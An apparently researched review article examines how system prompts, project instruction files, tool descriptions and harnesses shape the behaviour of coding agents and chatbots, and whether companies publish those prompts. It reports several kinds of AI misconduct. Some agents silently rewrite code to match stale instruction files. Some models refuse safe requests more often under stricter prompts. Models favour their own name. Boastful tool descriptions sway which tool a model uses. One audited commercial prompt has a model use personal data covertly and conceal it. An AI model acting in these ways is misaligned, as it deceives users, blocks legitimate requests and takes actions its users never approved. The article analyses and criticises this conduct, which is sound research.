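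However, when an agent ignores an instruction, that doesn't necessarily mean another instruction overruled it. In their main test, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, followed 85.9% of the rules that applied, but only 78.6% of those that went against models' usual habits. These percentages are approximate because another model judged most of the results.

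Mason argues that the agent that resolves a conflict can't also detect it. Xu and Wu (2026) got a different result for another kind of conflict in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as reporting messages with `print`, while all the existing code used another. Two agents then added a feature to each project, twice.

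| Without further instructions | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always told the user about the conflict in its final reply, but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI usually followed the file without mentioning the conflict. When it rewrote existing code, the project's original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs, so many users would have discovered the problem when their program broke.

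Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code in such cases and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported conflicts in every run. Xu and Wu think the agents had followed the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, whereas code arrives as a tool result, which companies train models to rank lower. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because an explicit instruction for exactly this case might have worked even if the agents had followed the file for another reason. The agents may also have been right to follow the file at first, since a team that has just decided to switch to `print` might update the file before the code.

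### Project instruction files

In its September 2025 prompt, OpenAI told Codex that an AGENTS.md project file applies to the folder that contains it and everything inside that folder, that a file deeper in the project takes precedence over one higher up, and that direct instructions in the prompt take precedence over both (*Codex system prompt*). Anthropic's Claude Code uses an equivalent file, CLAUDE.md, and introduces it to the model with a statement that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior".

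Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less-known ones whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried every task without a file and with one that a language model had generated. It also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. A task counted as solved if the finished code passed the task's tests.

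| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 300, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| A language model | 138, less-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| The developers | 138, less-known projects | +2.4% | About +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. With the developers' files, Claude Code's average cost per task rose 13%, from $1.15 to $1.30, while the average for Codex with GPT-5.2 rose 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54.

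The instruction files changed what the agents did. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. Many instruction files describe the project's layout, but these descriptions did not help agents find the right files sooner. One model kept searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although its text was already in the prompt.

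Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the project's other documentation. That seems right for the tasks they tested, but these files can also state requirements that tests don't check. If a team wants error messages in Norwegian, for example, an agent may write them in English and still pass every test.

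Mason cites this work as evidence that unnecessary instructions make agents perform worse. The current results support only the claim about cost.

A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), had similar results. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks, three times under each condition. With the full AGENTS.md, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed even a large effect. In one project, though, the file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about ten minutes sooner. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, but the warning gave the agent a fact it couldn't easily have guessed.

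Project files can also contradict themselves. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an automatic check flagged 28 conflicts, and a researcher confirmed 16 by hand. One file gave `packages/ui/components` as the location for new components and, a few lines later, gave `packages/components`. Files also go out of date. Xu and Wu found that, for 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own code repository included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

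### Shorter prompts for newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. According to Willison, the Claude Code team has also said that long lists of prohibitions can worsen the newest models' results.

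Older and smaller models kept the long version. Product Compass captured the prompts for *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* and found that Opus 4.8's had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including the rules against needless abstractions, error handling and comments. Programmers using the same version of Claude Code can therefore get quite different instructions depending on the model they choose.

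OpenAI had already written much shorter prompts for the models it trains specially for Codex. nilenso notes that the GPT-5.2-Codex prompt lacks the sections on autonomy and ambition, and thinks OpenAI probably trained the behaviour into the model. Some of the old instructions can also make a model stop before the work is finished. For this reason, OpenAI tells developers in its guide to a later Codex model to remove any request for an upfront plan or status updates.

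Mario Zechner's open-source agent Pi is the most minimal, with four tools and a main prompt of about 350 tokens. Zechner argues that today's leading models learned in training what a coding agent is and don't need a 10,000-token prompt to explain it.

Anthropic's result fits that view, but the deleted rules may never have had much effect on test scores. Coding evaluations mostly check whether the finished code works. Many of the old rules were about stray comments, unwanted extra features and commits that nobody asked for, which such evaluations would probably miss.

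## Separating the effect of the instructions from the effect of the model

Anthropic could measure the effect of the lines deleted from Claude Code's prompt because it could run the same model with and without them. Users can't run this comparison. They see only the answer, which depends on the model, the instructions, the harness and the request, and switching to another company's product usually changes all of these except the request.

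The prompt effect is the change in a measured behaviour when only the instructions change. To measure it, a researcher gives the same model the same requests under two sets of instructions, as OpenAI did when it scored tuned and untuned rewriting instructions for DALL-E 3. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the harness can change the size of a prompt's effect, so the harness has to stay the same too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the comparison no longer isolates the part under test if the tasks, token budget or scoring also change. Researchers also need to repeat each run, since a model can respond differently to identical text.

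### A worked example

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions under two prompts. Prompt 1 allows a search when it seems useful, and prompt 2 requires one before every factual answer. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many questions lead to a search.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Model B | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Gap between the models | 50 | 20 | |

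The prompt adds 40 searches for model A but only 10 for model B, which searches a lot even without it. When the prompt's effect depends on the model like this, it is called an interaction. The average effect is 25 searches, which isn't accurate for either model.

If one company sold model A with prompt 2 and another sold model B with prompt 1, users would see 60 searches from A and 70 from B, and might conclude that the models are nearly alike. If both models had the same prompt, the gap would be two to five times as large.

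*MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in test scores into a model part, a harness part and an interaction, and the same method works here. The overall average is 57.5 searches. The two models' averages are 17.5 above and below it, the two prompts' averages are 12.5 above and below it, and each cell is 7.5 away from the value those averages predict. Squaring these three numbers gives shares of 59% for the model, 30% for the prompt and 11% for the interaction. *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the harness's share, which would raise the prompt's share here to 41%, but one could equally add the interaction to the model's share. The percentage of behaviour attributed to prompts therefore depends on this choice, and even more on how different the tested prompts were.

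### Refusals

A stricter prompt can make a model refuse more dangerous requests in two ways. The model may get better at recognising them, or it may refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these with two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones it refuses, then:

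- discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a lower value means more refusals

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For example, a model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If a new prompt moves these rates to 93% and 31%, d′ is still about 2, but c falls to about −0.5. The model refuses more unsafe requests only because it has become more cautious overall.

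Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything harmful. They report partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| | Ability to tell unsafe from safe | Readiness to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Which priority the prompt set | 0.080 | 0.286 |

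All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, but no priority reliably made them better at telling the requests apart. The evidence is strongest for the ten open models, which each received 850 requests, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30. The prompts were also short statements of one priority, so a full product prompt could have a different effect.

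*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested nine models under four prompt conditions and found a similarly uneven effect. The prompts most affected whether a model left important decisions to the user and least affected whether it corrected misinformation. Models in the middle of the ranking swapped places under different prompts, but the leading models kept their lead.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested Claude models for unwanted habits picked up from their training data, first without and then with Anthropic's published system prompts. With the prompts, the habits became much rarer but didn't disappear. The results don't show whether the detailed instructions were responsible or whether any extra text before the request would have helped.

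### One line about identity

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) showed that a single line can reverse a result. They gave a model a list of positive and negative words and had it write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. A model with no preference would score 50%, and one that gave every positive word to its own name and every negative word to its rival's would score 100%.

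| GPT-4o's preference for its own name | Over Claude | Over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's web interface | 90% | 98% |
| API, no line about identity | 51% | 53% |
| API, told that it is ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| API, told that it is the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The three API rows are a well-controlled comparison because only the identity line changed. The comparison between the web interface and the API is less controlled, because ChatGPT has a much longer system prompt and its own tools, and the researchers couldn't remove the identity line from that prompt. They showed that the line is enough to produce the preference, which makes it the most likely explanation for the web result but doesn't prove it.

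Lehr and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" mentions the name but didn't have the same effect, and telling Gemini to be unbiased didn't change its preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference was harder to reverse than GPT-4o's. Telling it that it was GPT lowered its preference for the name Gemini from 99% to 56%.

None of these prompts contained an instruction for the model to favour itself. The tendency presumably comes from training, and the prompt determines which company benefits. GPT-4o would have seemed neutral to a researcher who tested only the API and heavily biased to one who tested only ChatGPT.

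### How a tool's description affects its use

Tool definitions are instructions too, and their wording can have a very large effect. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. They ran 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, each with the tools in both orders. The table shows how often a model correctly used the edited tool and the original. The figures can add up to more than 100% because a model could call both.

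| Added to one description | GPT-4.1, edited and original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited and original |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective function and "should be called whenever possible" | 78.3%, 10.5% | 66.9%, 8.5% |
| It is actively maintained | 79.7%, 18.6% | 47.7%, 27.1% |
| Google developed it | 66.7%, 46.5% | 37.4%, 37.6% |
| An example of its use | 47.3%, 41.9% | 46.7%, 29.3% |

Adding a boastful sentence to a tool's description made both GPT-4.1 and Qwen use it more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool. Google's name affected GPT-4.1's choice of tool but not Qwen's, which is another interaction between instructions and model. The order of the tools also mattered. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen never correctly used the second.

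The edits hardly changed how often the models completed the task, so they affected which tool the models chose and not how well they used it. The models in the test also had nothing but the edited wording to choose by. In a real product, the tools usually do different things, and that difference would influence the choice along with any boastful wording.

Wording can also determine whether a model calls a tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked six open models questions from five subjects, wording the instructions for each question in five ways. One question was how many heavy atoms a molecule has, and a tool could count them. Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly under four of the wordings. Under the other, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

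A model's accuracy is a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀), where c is the share of questions on which it calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time with the tool and 45% without it. If rewording the instructions cuts its calls from 95% to 65% of questions, its accuracy drops from 96% to 80%, even though the model and the tool are the same.

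For the molecule questions, the accuracy gap between a typical pair of models varied by 17 percentage points across the five wordings. When the prompt included the tool's answer, the gap varied by only 2 points. The models tested with a second version of the tool description also showed no detectable extra variation. An evaluator who uses only one wording could easily conclude that a model lacks knowledge of chemistry when it just tends not to call the tool.

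### When instructions multiply

A long prompt can't have its full intended effect if the model follows only some of it. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored an experiment in which 24 model configurations wrote reports that had to include between 10 and 500 given keywords. With 10 keywords, the models included 92% to 100% of them. With 500, the best included 69% and the worst 7%.

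Adding a few rules to a prompt can make a model break a rule it would otherwise follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on the length of each line of code 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 20% of the time with five more rules. Claude 3.5 dropped from 97% to 2%. These models are old, but *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) also reports a distinct drop in compliance for nearly all its models once a prompt has more than 15 constraints.

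Following every rule is much harder than following most of them. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review, describes a test of five models in which almost every answer broke at least one rule once there were 80 of them. Even a model that followed each of 80 rules 97% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of them in only about 9% of answers. At 95%, it would do so in less than 2%.

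Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that adding instructions creates more conflicts between them, and that these conflicts explain an important part of the decline in instruction following. In transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found requests that combined "leave documentation as appropriate" with "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic says Claude usually works out what the user wants but has to think harder to do so.

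These tests are probably harsher than most product prompts. A report with 500 required keywords has to satisfy 500 rules at once, while a chat prompt with hundreds of rules may have only a dozen that apply to a question about the weather. *Instruction Capacity* also notes that repeating an instruction at the end of a prompt often restores compliance to 90% or more. Companies may therefore have had good reason for some of the repetition in their prompts.

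### Swapping a coding agent's prompt

In February 2026, Breunig and a co-author at nilenso ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness with two different prompts, Claude Code's own and Codex's. The problems came from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. With the Codex prompt, the agent read the documentation thoroughly and then wrote its solution in one go. With the Claude Code prompt, it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it.

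This is good evidence that the prompt affects how an agent works, although the article doesn't give the number of tasks or count the behaviours. The article also claims that the prompt determines whether a model reaches its best performance, but its test can't support this because every combination solved every problem.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. With only the report, agents tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of cases. When told to either fix the problem or abstain, they did so in 81.5%. Agents told to reproduce the bug first realised that it was gone in 79.5% of cases, close to the 81.0% for those told to fix or abstain. But they correctly left the code alone in only 65.5% of all cases, compared with 80.5% for the fix-or-abstain instruction. Many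 agents evidently needed to be told that they could leave the code unchanged. The instructions were part of the task, not the system prompt, but the model stayed the same.

A single line in a product's prompt can also affect how well the agent codes. While investigating complaints about Claude Code in April 2026, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and reran its evaluations. It found that a new line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Several weeks of testing before the release had missed this. The decline had two other causes, a lower default setting for how long the model reasons and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, so the prompt accounted for only part of it.

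### Changing the whole harness

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, gpt-5.2-codex. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so this is a gain of about 12. People could easily cite it as proof of what a better prompt can do, but Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, lists many changes besides the prompt:

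- instructions to plan, build, test and fix
- code that stops the agent before it finishes and reminds it to check its work
- a map of the folders and a list of installed tools, which the harness adds at the start
- warnings about the remaining time
- a message suggesting a new approach after many edits to one file
- different amounts of reasoning at different stages

The amount of reasoning alone could move the score by nearly 10 points. The agent scored 53.9% at the highest reasoning setting, where it often ran out of time, and 63.6% at the next one down. LangChain also chose its changes by studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. The result shows that a harness can matter a lot, but not how much of the gain came from the instructions.

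Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, did nearly the reverse, running two models on 50 tasks in three harnesses with almost identical system prompts. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The harnesses also failed in different ways: Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK sometimes submitted a plausible but wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A user might think they had seen an honest model, an overconfident one and a slow one, even though the harnesses were running the same model with almost the same prompt.

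None of these comparisons shows whether switching harnesses changes the results more than rerunning the same one does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested this with seven models in three harnesses by counting how many of 45 hard programming tasks switched between success and failure from one run to another.

| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
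|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

The system prompt and tool definitions came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, but their average scores differed by only 0.2 points across four models and a larger set of about 445 tasks. The extra text could have helped while something else in Claude Code hurt performance, but it is unlikely that the two effects would cancel out so closely.

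Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't let the model continue a reply that had hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. Cost varied much more, and one model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

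Other studies also find that the model matters more for success. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the range of scores between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the model's ability outweighed the design of the software around it. Khatri's suggested explanation, from the tests of project instruction files, is that agents failed because they couldn't write the solution, not because they lacked information a file could supply.

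Users tend to blame the model for a perceived decline even when it follows an update to the harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such complaints and reports a test of 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 tasks, all with the same model. Success didn't improve significantly across the releases, but token use nearly doubled.

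### Amplifying's study of technology choices

When a programmer asks a coding agent to "add a database" without naming one, the agent has to choose which to use. Ong and Vikati (2026) studied these choices for the research firm Amplifying in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They wrote 100 open-ended requests and tried each one in whichever of four small projects it suited, three times with each of three Claude models. Another Claude Code agent identified the main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

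In some categories, Claude Code picked the same product almost every time. GitHub Actions accounted for 94% of its picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe for 91% of those for payments. In 12% of all cases, it wrote its own solution instead of using an existing product.

Ong concludes in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that such preferences come mostly from training data and the agent's surroundings, not from the system prompt. The main argument is that the prompts of Claude Code and Codex don't name any of these products. Rewording a request also left the choice unchanged about 76% of the time.

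Both facts are relevant, but neither comes from a test of the system prompt. Ong and Vikati never removed or changed it, and they say the recommendations reflect training data, tuning and system prompt together. The 76% figure concerns the wording of the user's request. A prompt can also influence a choice without naming a product. For example, the passage Ong quotes is an instruction never to assume that a library is available, which could well encourage Claude Code to write its own code.

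The study has better evidence about the effect of the project the agent is working on. With the same models and the same version of Claude Code, the agent always chose Vercel to host the JavaScript projects and usually chose Railway for the Python one, so something about the project must have caused the difference. Training data remains a good explanation for the overall pattern, since it is hard to see why else a model would favour Stripe when its prompt doesn't mention it.

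Instructions that name a tool can override such a default. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents rarely used `uv` unless a project file mentioned it. Amplifying could test how much the rest of the prompt matters by repeating its runs with the system prompt cut to a single sentence.

### What has been tested

Together, the experiments suggest the following division between the effects of the instructions and those of the model. "The model" here includes its size and design as well as its training, because none of these studies retrained a model to see what changed.

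| Main influence | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| The instructions | The name a model goes by, which of two equivalent tools it picks, the order in which an agent works |
| The model | Telling unsafe requests from safe ones, solving hard programming tasks |
| Both | How readily a model refuses, how often it searches, whether it favours itself over rivals |
| Not tested separately | Default choices of software, accuracy of citations, wrongful copyright refusals |

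Roughly speaking, instructions have the most influence where a model could do what they ask or something else equally well, and less where the task is hard for it. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) fits this pattern. The choice of prompt explained 43% of the variation in how similar the answers were on school mathematics problems, where a model can set out its working in many ways, but under 2% on exam questions with one standard answer. Prompts can still affect ability, since Anthropic's word limits made Claude Code worse at coding.

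### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness and instructions. Vats and Golev point out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another, and that the lower-scoring run used 65 times as many input tokens. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better, so a ranking of the models could depend on which harness the evaluator picked.

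A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can affect the score more than the instructions or the model does. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Chance can also hide real differences: Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

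Scores from the API also don't carry over exactly to the chat apps that most people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the closest matching API models, using identical questions. Across nine benchmarks, the API versions scored 3.4 points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in the API.

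The researchers then added circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to their API requests. This changed some results but didn't reliably close the gap. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, or the cause may lie elsewhere in the product. The companies also don't reveal exactly which version of a model the app uses, so some of the gap could come from the model.

The differences can be much larger for behaviour that companies specifically try to control. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the ChatGPT app with GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often as the same model did through the API. With GPT-5, the app and the API differed less, and the app behaved somewhat worse overall. Testing only the API would therefore have made the app look worse than it was with GPT-4o and better than it was with GPT-5.

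## What users are told, and whether the instructions should be published

A user who wonders why an assistant refused a request, or why a picture came out oddly, can ask the assistant. Companies often have sensible reasons for hidden instructions that make its answer less useful, but such instructions also make users more likely to misjudge what the assistant did.

### Instructions that hide their own effect

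| What the company told the model | Plausible reason | What the user may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023: don't list or refer to the image captions | The captions were long, and users could open them by clicking on a picture | That ChatGPT had added details, such as a person's descent |
| ChatGPT, from November 2023: don't discuss copyright policies | The model could get the law wrong | Why a request for Sonic produced a different hedgehog |
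| Claude 4, 2025: don't mention copyright needlessly | Few people want a legal lecture with their news | That a summary is short because of a word limit |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026: when refusing for child safety, state the principle but not which cues led to the refusal | The details would help someone reword the request | Which words caused a mistaken refusal |

The child-safety rule has the best justification. Anthropic explains in the prompt that describing the boundary teaches people how to get around it. It applies the rule to Claude's reasoning as well as its reply. A parent whose harmless request is mistakenly refused still learns which principle was involved.

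That argument hardly works for copyright. Users who know that quotations must have fewer than 15 words can't do much harm with that knowledge, but they can decide to open the article instead. The caption rule was also stricter than necessary. ChatGPT could have kept the captions out of the chat and still said in one sentence that it had added details to the request.

In a long conversation, Anthropic can also append a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. If Claude's tone suddenly changes as a result, the user may not know why.

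According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), most providers tell the model to keep the whole prompt secret, and Microsoft workshop material recommends that a model "respectfully decline" requests to reveal its rules. xAI has used a milder instruction for its Grok assistant, telling it not to mention the guidelines unless the user explicitly asks. This keeps the guidelines out of ordinary answers without hiding them from users who ask.

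### What users know and want

Neumann and colleagues sorted 1,309 system prompts into seven topics. They then surveyed 109 English-speaking users, showing them real examples from each topic.

About 43% of participants said they had known such instructions existed, 45% had suspected it and 12% had been unaware. These figures probably overstate what the public knows. The survey opened with an explanation of system prompts, and once something has been explained, it's easy to feel you had suspected it all along. The participants were also keen users, with 44% using AI at least once a day.

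| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you want to see system prompts? | 68% definitely, 21% in some situations, 11% no |
| In what form? | 27% the complete text, 23% a summary, the rest various partial forms |
| Is the security risk a valid argument against publishing? | 73% yes |
| Do you want some influence over the prompt? | 79% yes |
| Do you want to edit it without restrictions? | 8% yes |

Most participants accepted that publication carries risks and wanted it anyway. Ticking a box takes little effort, though, and few people would spend more than an hour and a half reading the extracted Opus 4.8 prompt. Participants most often wanted disclosure at first use, after an update, and on demand in the settings. One participant became curious about the prompt when an assistant refused an innocent request, which seems like a good time for a short explanation.

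Participants showed the least interest in "deployment and operation", the topic that covers tools. It got 7.6% of the choices when they picked particular topics to see, while legal and safety compliance got 20.5% and response quality got 20.2%. The label is probably part of the reason, so the low share may not mean that users don't care about tool instructions, which make up most of the hidden text. Search rules affect whether an answer is up to date, and quotation limits are about legal compliance, so users might well want to see both if someone explained what they do.

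### An audit of 88 prompts

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, asked whether system prompts serve the people who use the products. AISPA stands for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance, and it scores instructions on eight dimensions, including truthfulness, privacy, tool safety and respect for the user's control. The audit had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out relevant passages, usually single sentences, and labelled each as protective (+1) or problematic (−1).
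2. Six trained people checked the labels, rejected weak ones and could add passages that Claude had missed.
3. Three experts reviewed the rest. A problematic label survived only if all three agreed.

Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) had one on every dimension, and 14 of those 21 were general chatbots. In 34 products (38.6%), the experts found at least one instruction that worked against users. One prompt told the model to use personal information "subtly" in its replies and never to reveal that it was accessing that information. This instruction is much harder to defend than ChatGPT's silence about captions, because its only obvious purpose is to keep users from noticing.

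#### Tool safety

Some of the instructions in the audit directly affect what an agent does with its tools:

| Instruction | Label |
|---|---|
| Never suggest malicious or harmful commands | Protective |
| "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less" | Protective |
| If a command doesn't show the expected output, assume it worked and continue | Problematic |
| If told to run a trigger that makes no sense, don't run it and don't tell the user | Problematic |

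The third instruction could do damage. For example, an agent told to back up a folder and then delete the original will delete the only copy if the backup fails and the error message doesn't reach it. The instruction may exist because some terminals don't return output reliably, and an agent that waited for output could get stuck. A safer version would let the agent assume success only for steps that are easy to undo.

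The most common kind of problem, found in 18.2% of the products, concerned the user's control. Lin and colleagues found it especially in coding assistants and other agents whose prompts included instructions to carry out a plan without asking for confirmation. Whether this works against users depends on the job, since someone who leaves an agent to fix bugs overnight doesn't want it to stop and wait for an answer.

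The audit also covers only a small part of the text about tools. It leaves out instructions that define what the product does, such as "use the memory tool to store preferences", and scores only additions such as a ban on storing private data. It would therefore leave out most rules on how often to search.

#### Problems with the scoring and sources

The headline figure of 3,249 instructions doesn't match the final data, which have 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. Only 74 of the labels, about 3%, are problematic, though requiring all three experts to agree may have kept that number low. The claim that roughly 40% of products work against their users in some way is therefore based on about two labels per affected product.

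Anthropic ranks first, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Its own model, Claude, did the first round of labelling and was told which company was behind each prompt. Human reviewers could correct wrong labels, but would have found it harder to notice problematic sentences that Claude had missed. Repeating the first round with another company's model and the company names removed would show whether this affected the labels.

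The ranking also favours long prompts because it counts labels. Between 2024 and 2025, the average number of protective instructions rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000. Protective instructions therefore fell from about 1.7 per 1,000 characters to at most 1.3.

The prompts came from six public collections, and 38 of the 88 had no second copy to compare with. Of the other 50, 22 overlapped by more than 70% with another copy. A copy with a low overlap may still be genuine. The audited prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 has 102,000 characters, while another copy has 237,000 because it includes full tool definitions. With the measure used, those two could score at most 60% even if the longer one contained the shorter one word for word. Because the audited copy lacks the full definitions, the auditors scored the Opus prompt for tool safety without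 much of its tool text.

Finally, some of the 88 "products" are successive versions of one chatbot, including early versions of Grok, so 38.6% isn't the share of today's products with a problematic instruction. The examples are more useful than the percentages because they show that some commercial prompts contain instructions against users' interests, though the audit didn't test whether the models followed them.

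### What the companies publish

The four companies differ in which parts of their instructions they make public:

| | Chat prompts | Tool instructions in chat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for each current model, with dated changes | Mostly unpublished | Not published separately, but readable in the installed program |
| OpenAI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Codex CLI's code is public |
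| Google | Unpublished | Unpublished | Gemini CLI's code is public |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok and its bot on X | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Anthropic started its public archive in August 2024 and promised to keep it current (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, praises Anthropic for continuous transparency about prompts.

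The archive leaves out some versions of the system prompt as well as the tool text. Anthropic now states that the published version is used in some chats with web search turned off, and that chats with search on use other versions, which it doesn't publish. This probably explains why the published and extracted Opus 4.7 prompts differ on office holders. Users with search on therefore can't read even the non-tool part of the prompt for their own chat.

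The entries for OpenAI and Google are based on Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which found that neither company disclosed the prompts for its leading systems in July 2025. Willison's statement in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish its chat prompts suggests that neither had started doing so. But the statement leaves out xAI, whose GitHub page lists a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot that answers on X. Willison may have thought the collection was too out of date to count, or may not have considered xAI a major lab.

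### Grok and the case for publication

xAI began publishing after an embarrassment. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the prompt, as it had three months earlier when Grok briefly suppressed answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. It then put its prompts on GitHub and promised regular updates.

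After Grok made antisemitic posts in July 2025, outsiders could follow xAI's response through the public record of its prompts. Neumann and colleagues show that on 9 July xAI removed a line permitting well-supported "politically incorrect" claims, on 12 July it added a similar one, and on 15 July it made more changes. However, xAI blamed a different instruction, which told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison couldn't find that text in the published history. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison recommended a system that publishes every new prompt automatically.

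Publishing instructions makes a company more accountable only if the published text is what the model receives. Even when a company publishes its instructions, extracted copies remain useful because outsiders can check the published text against them.

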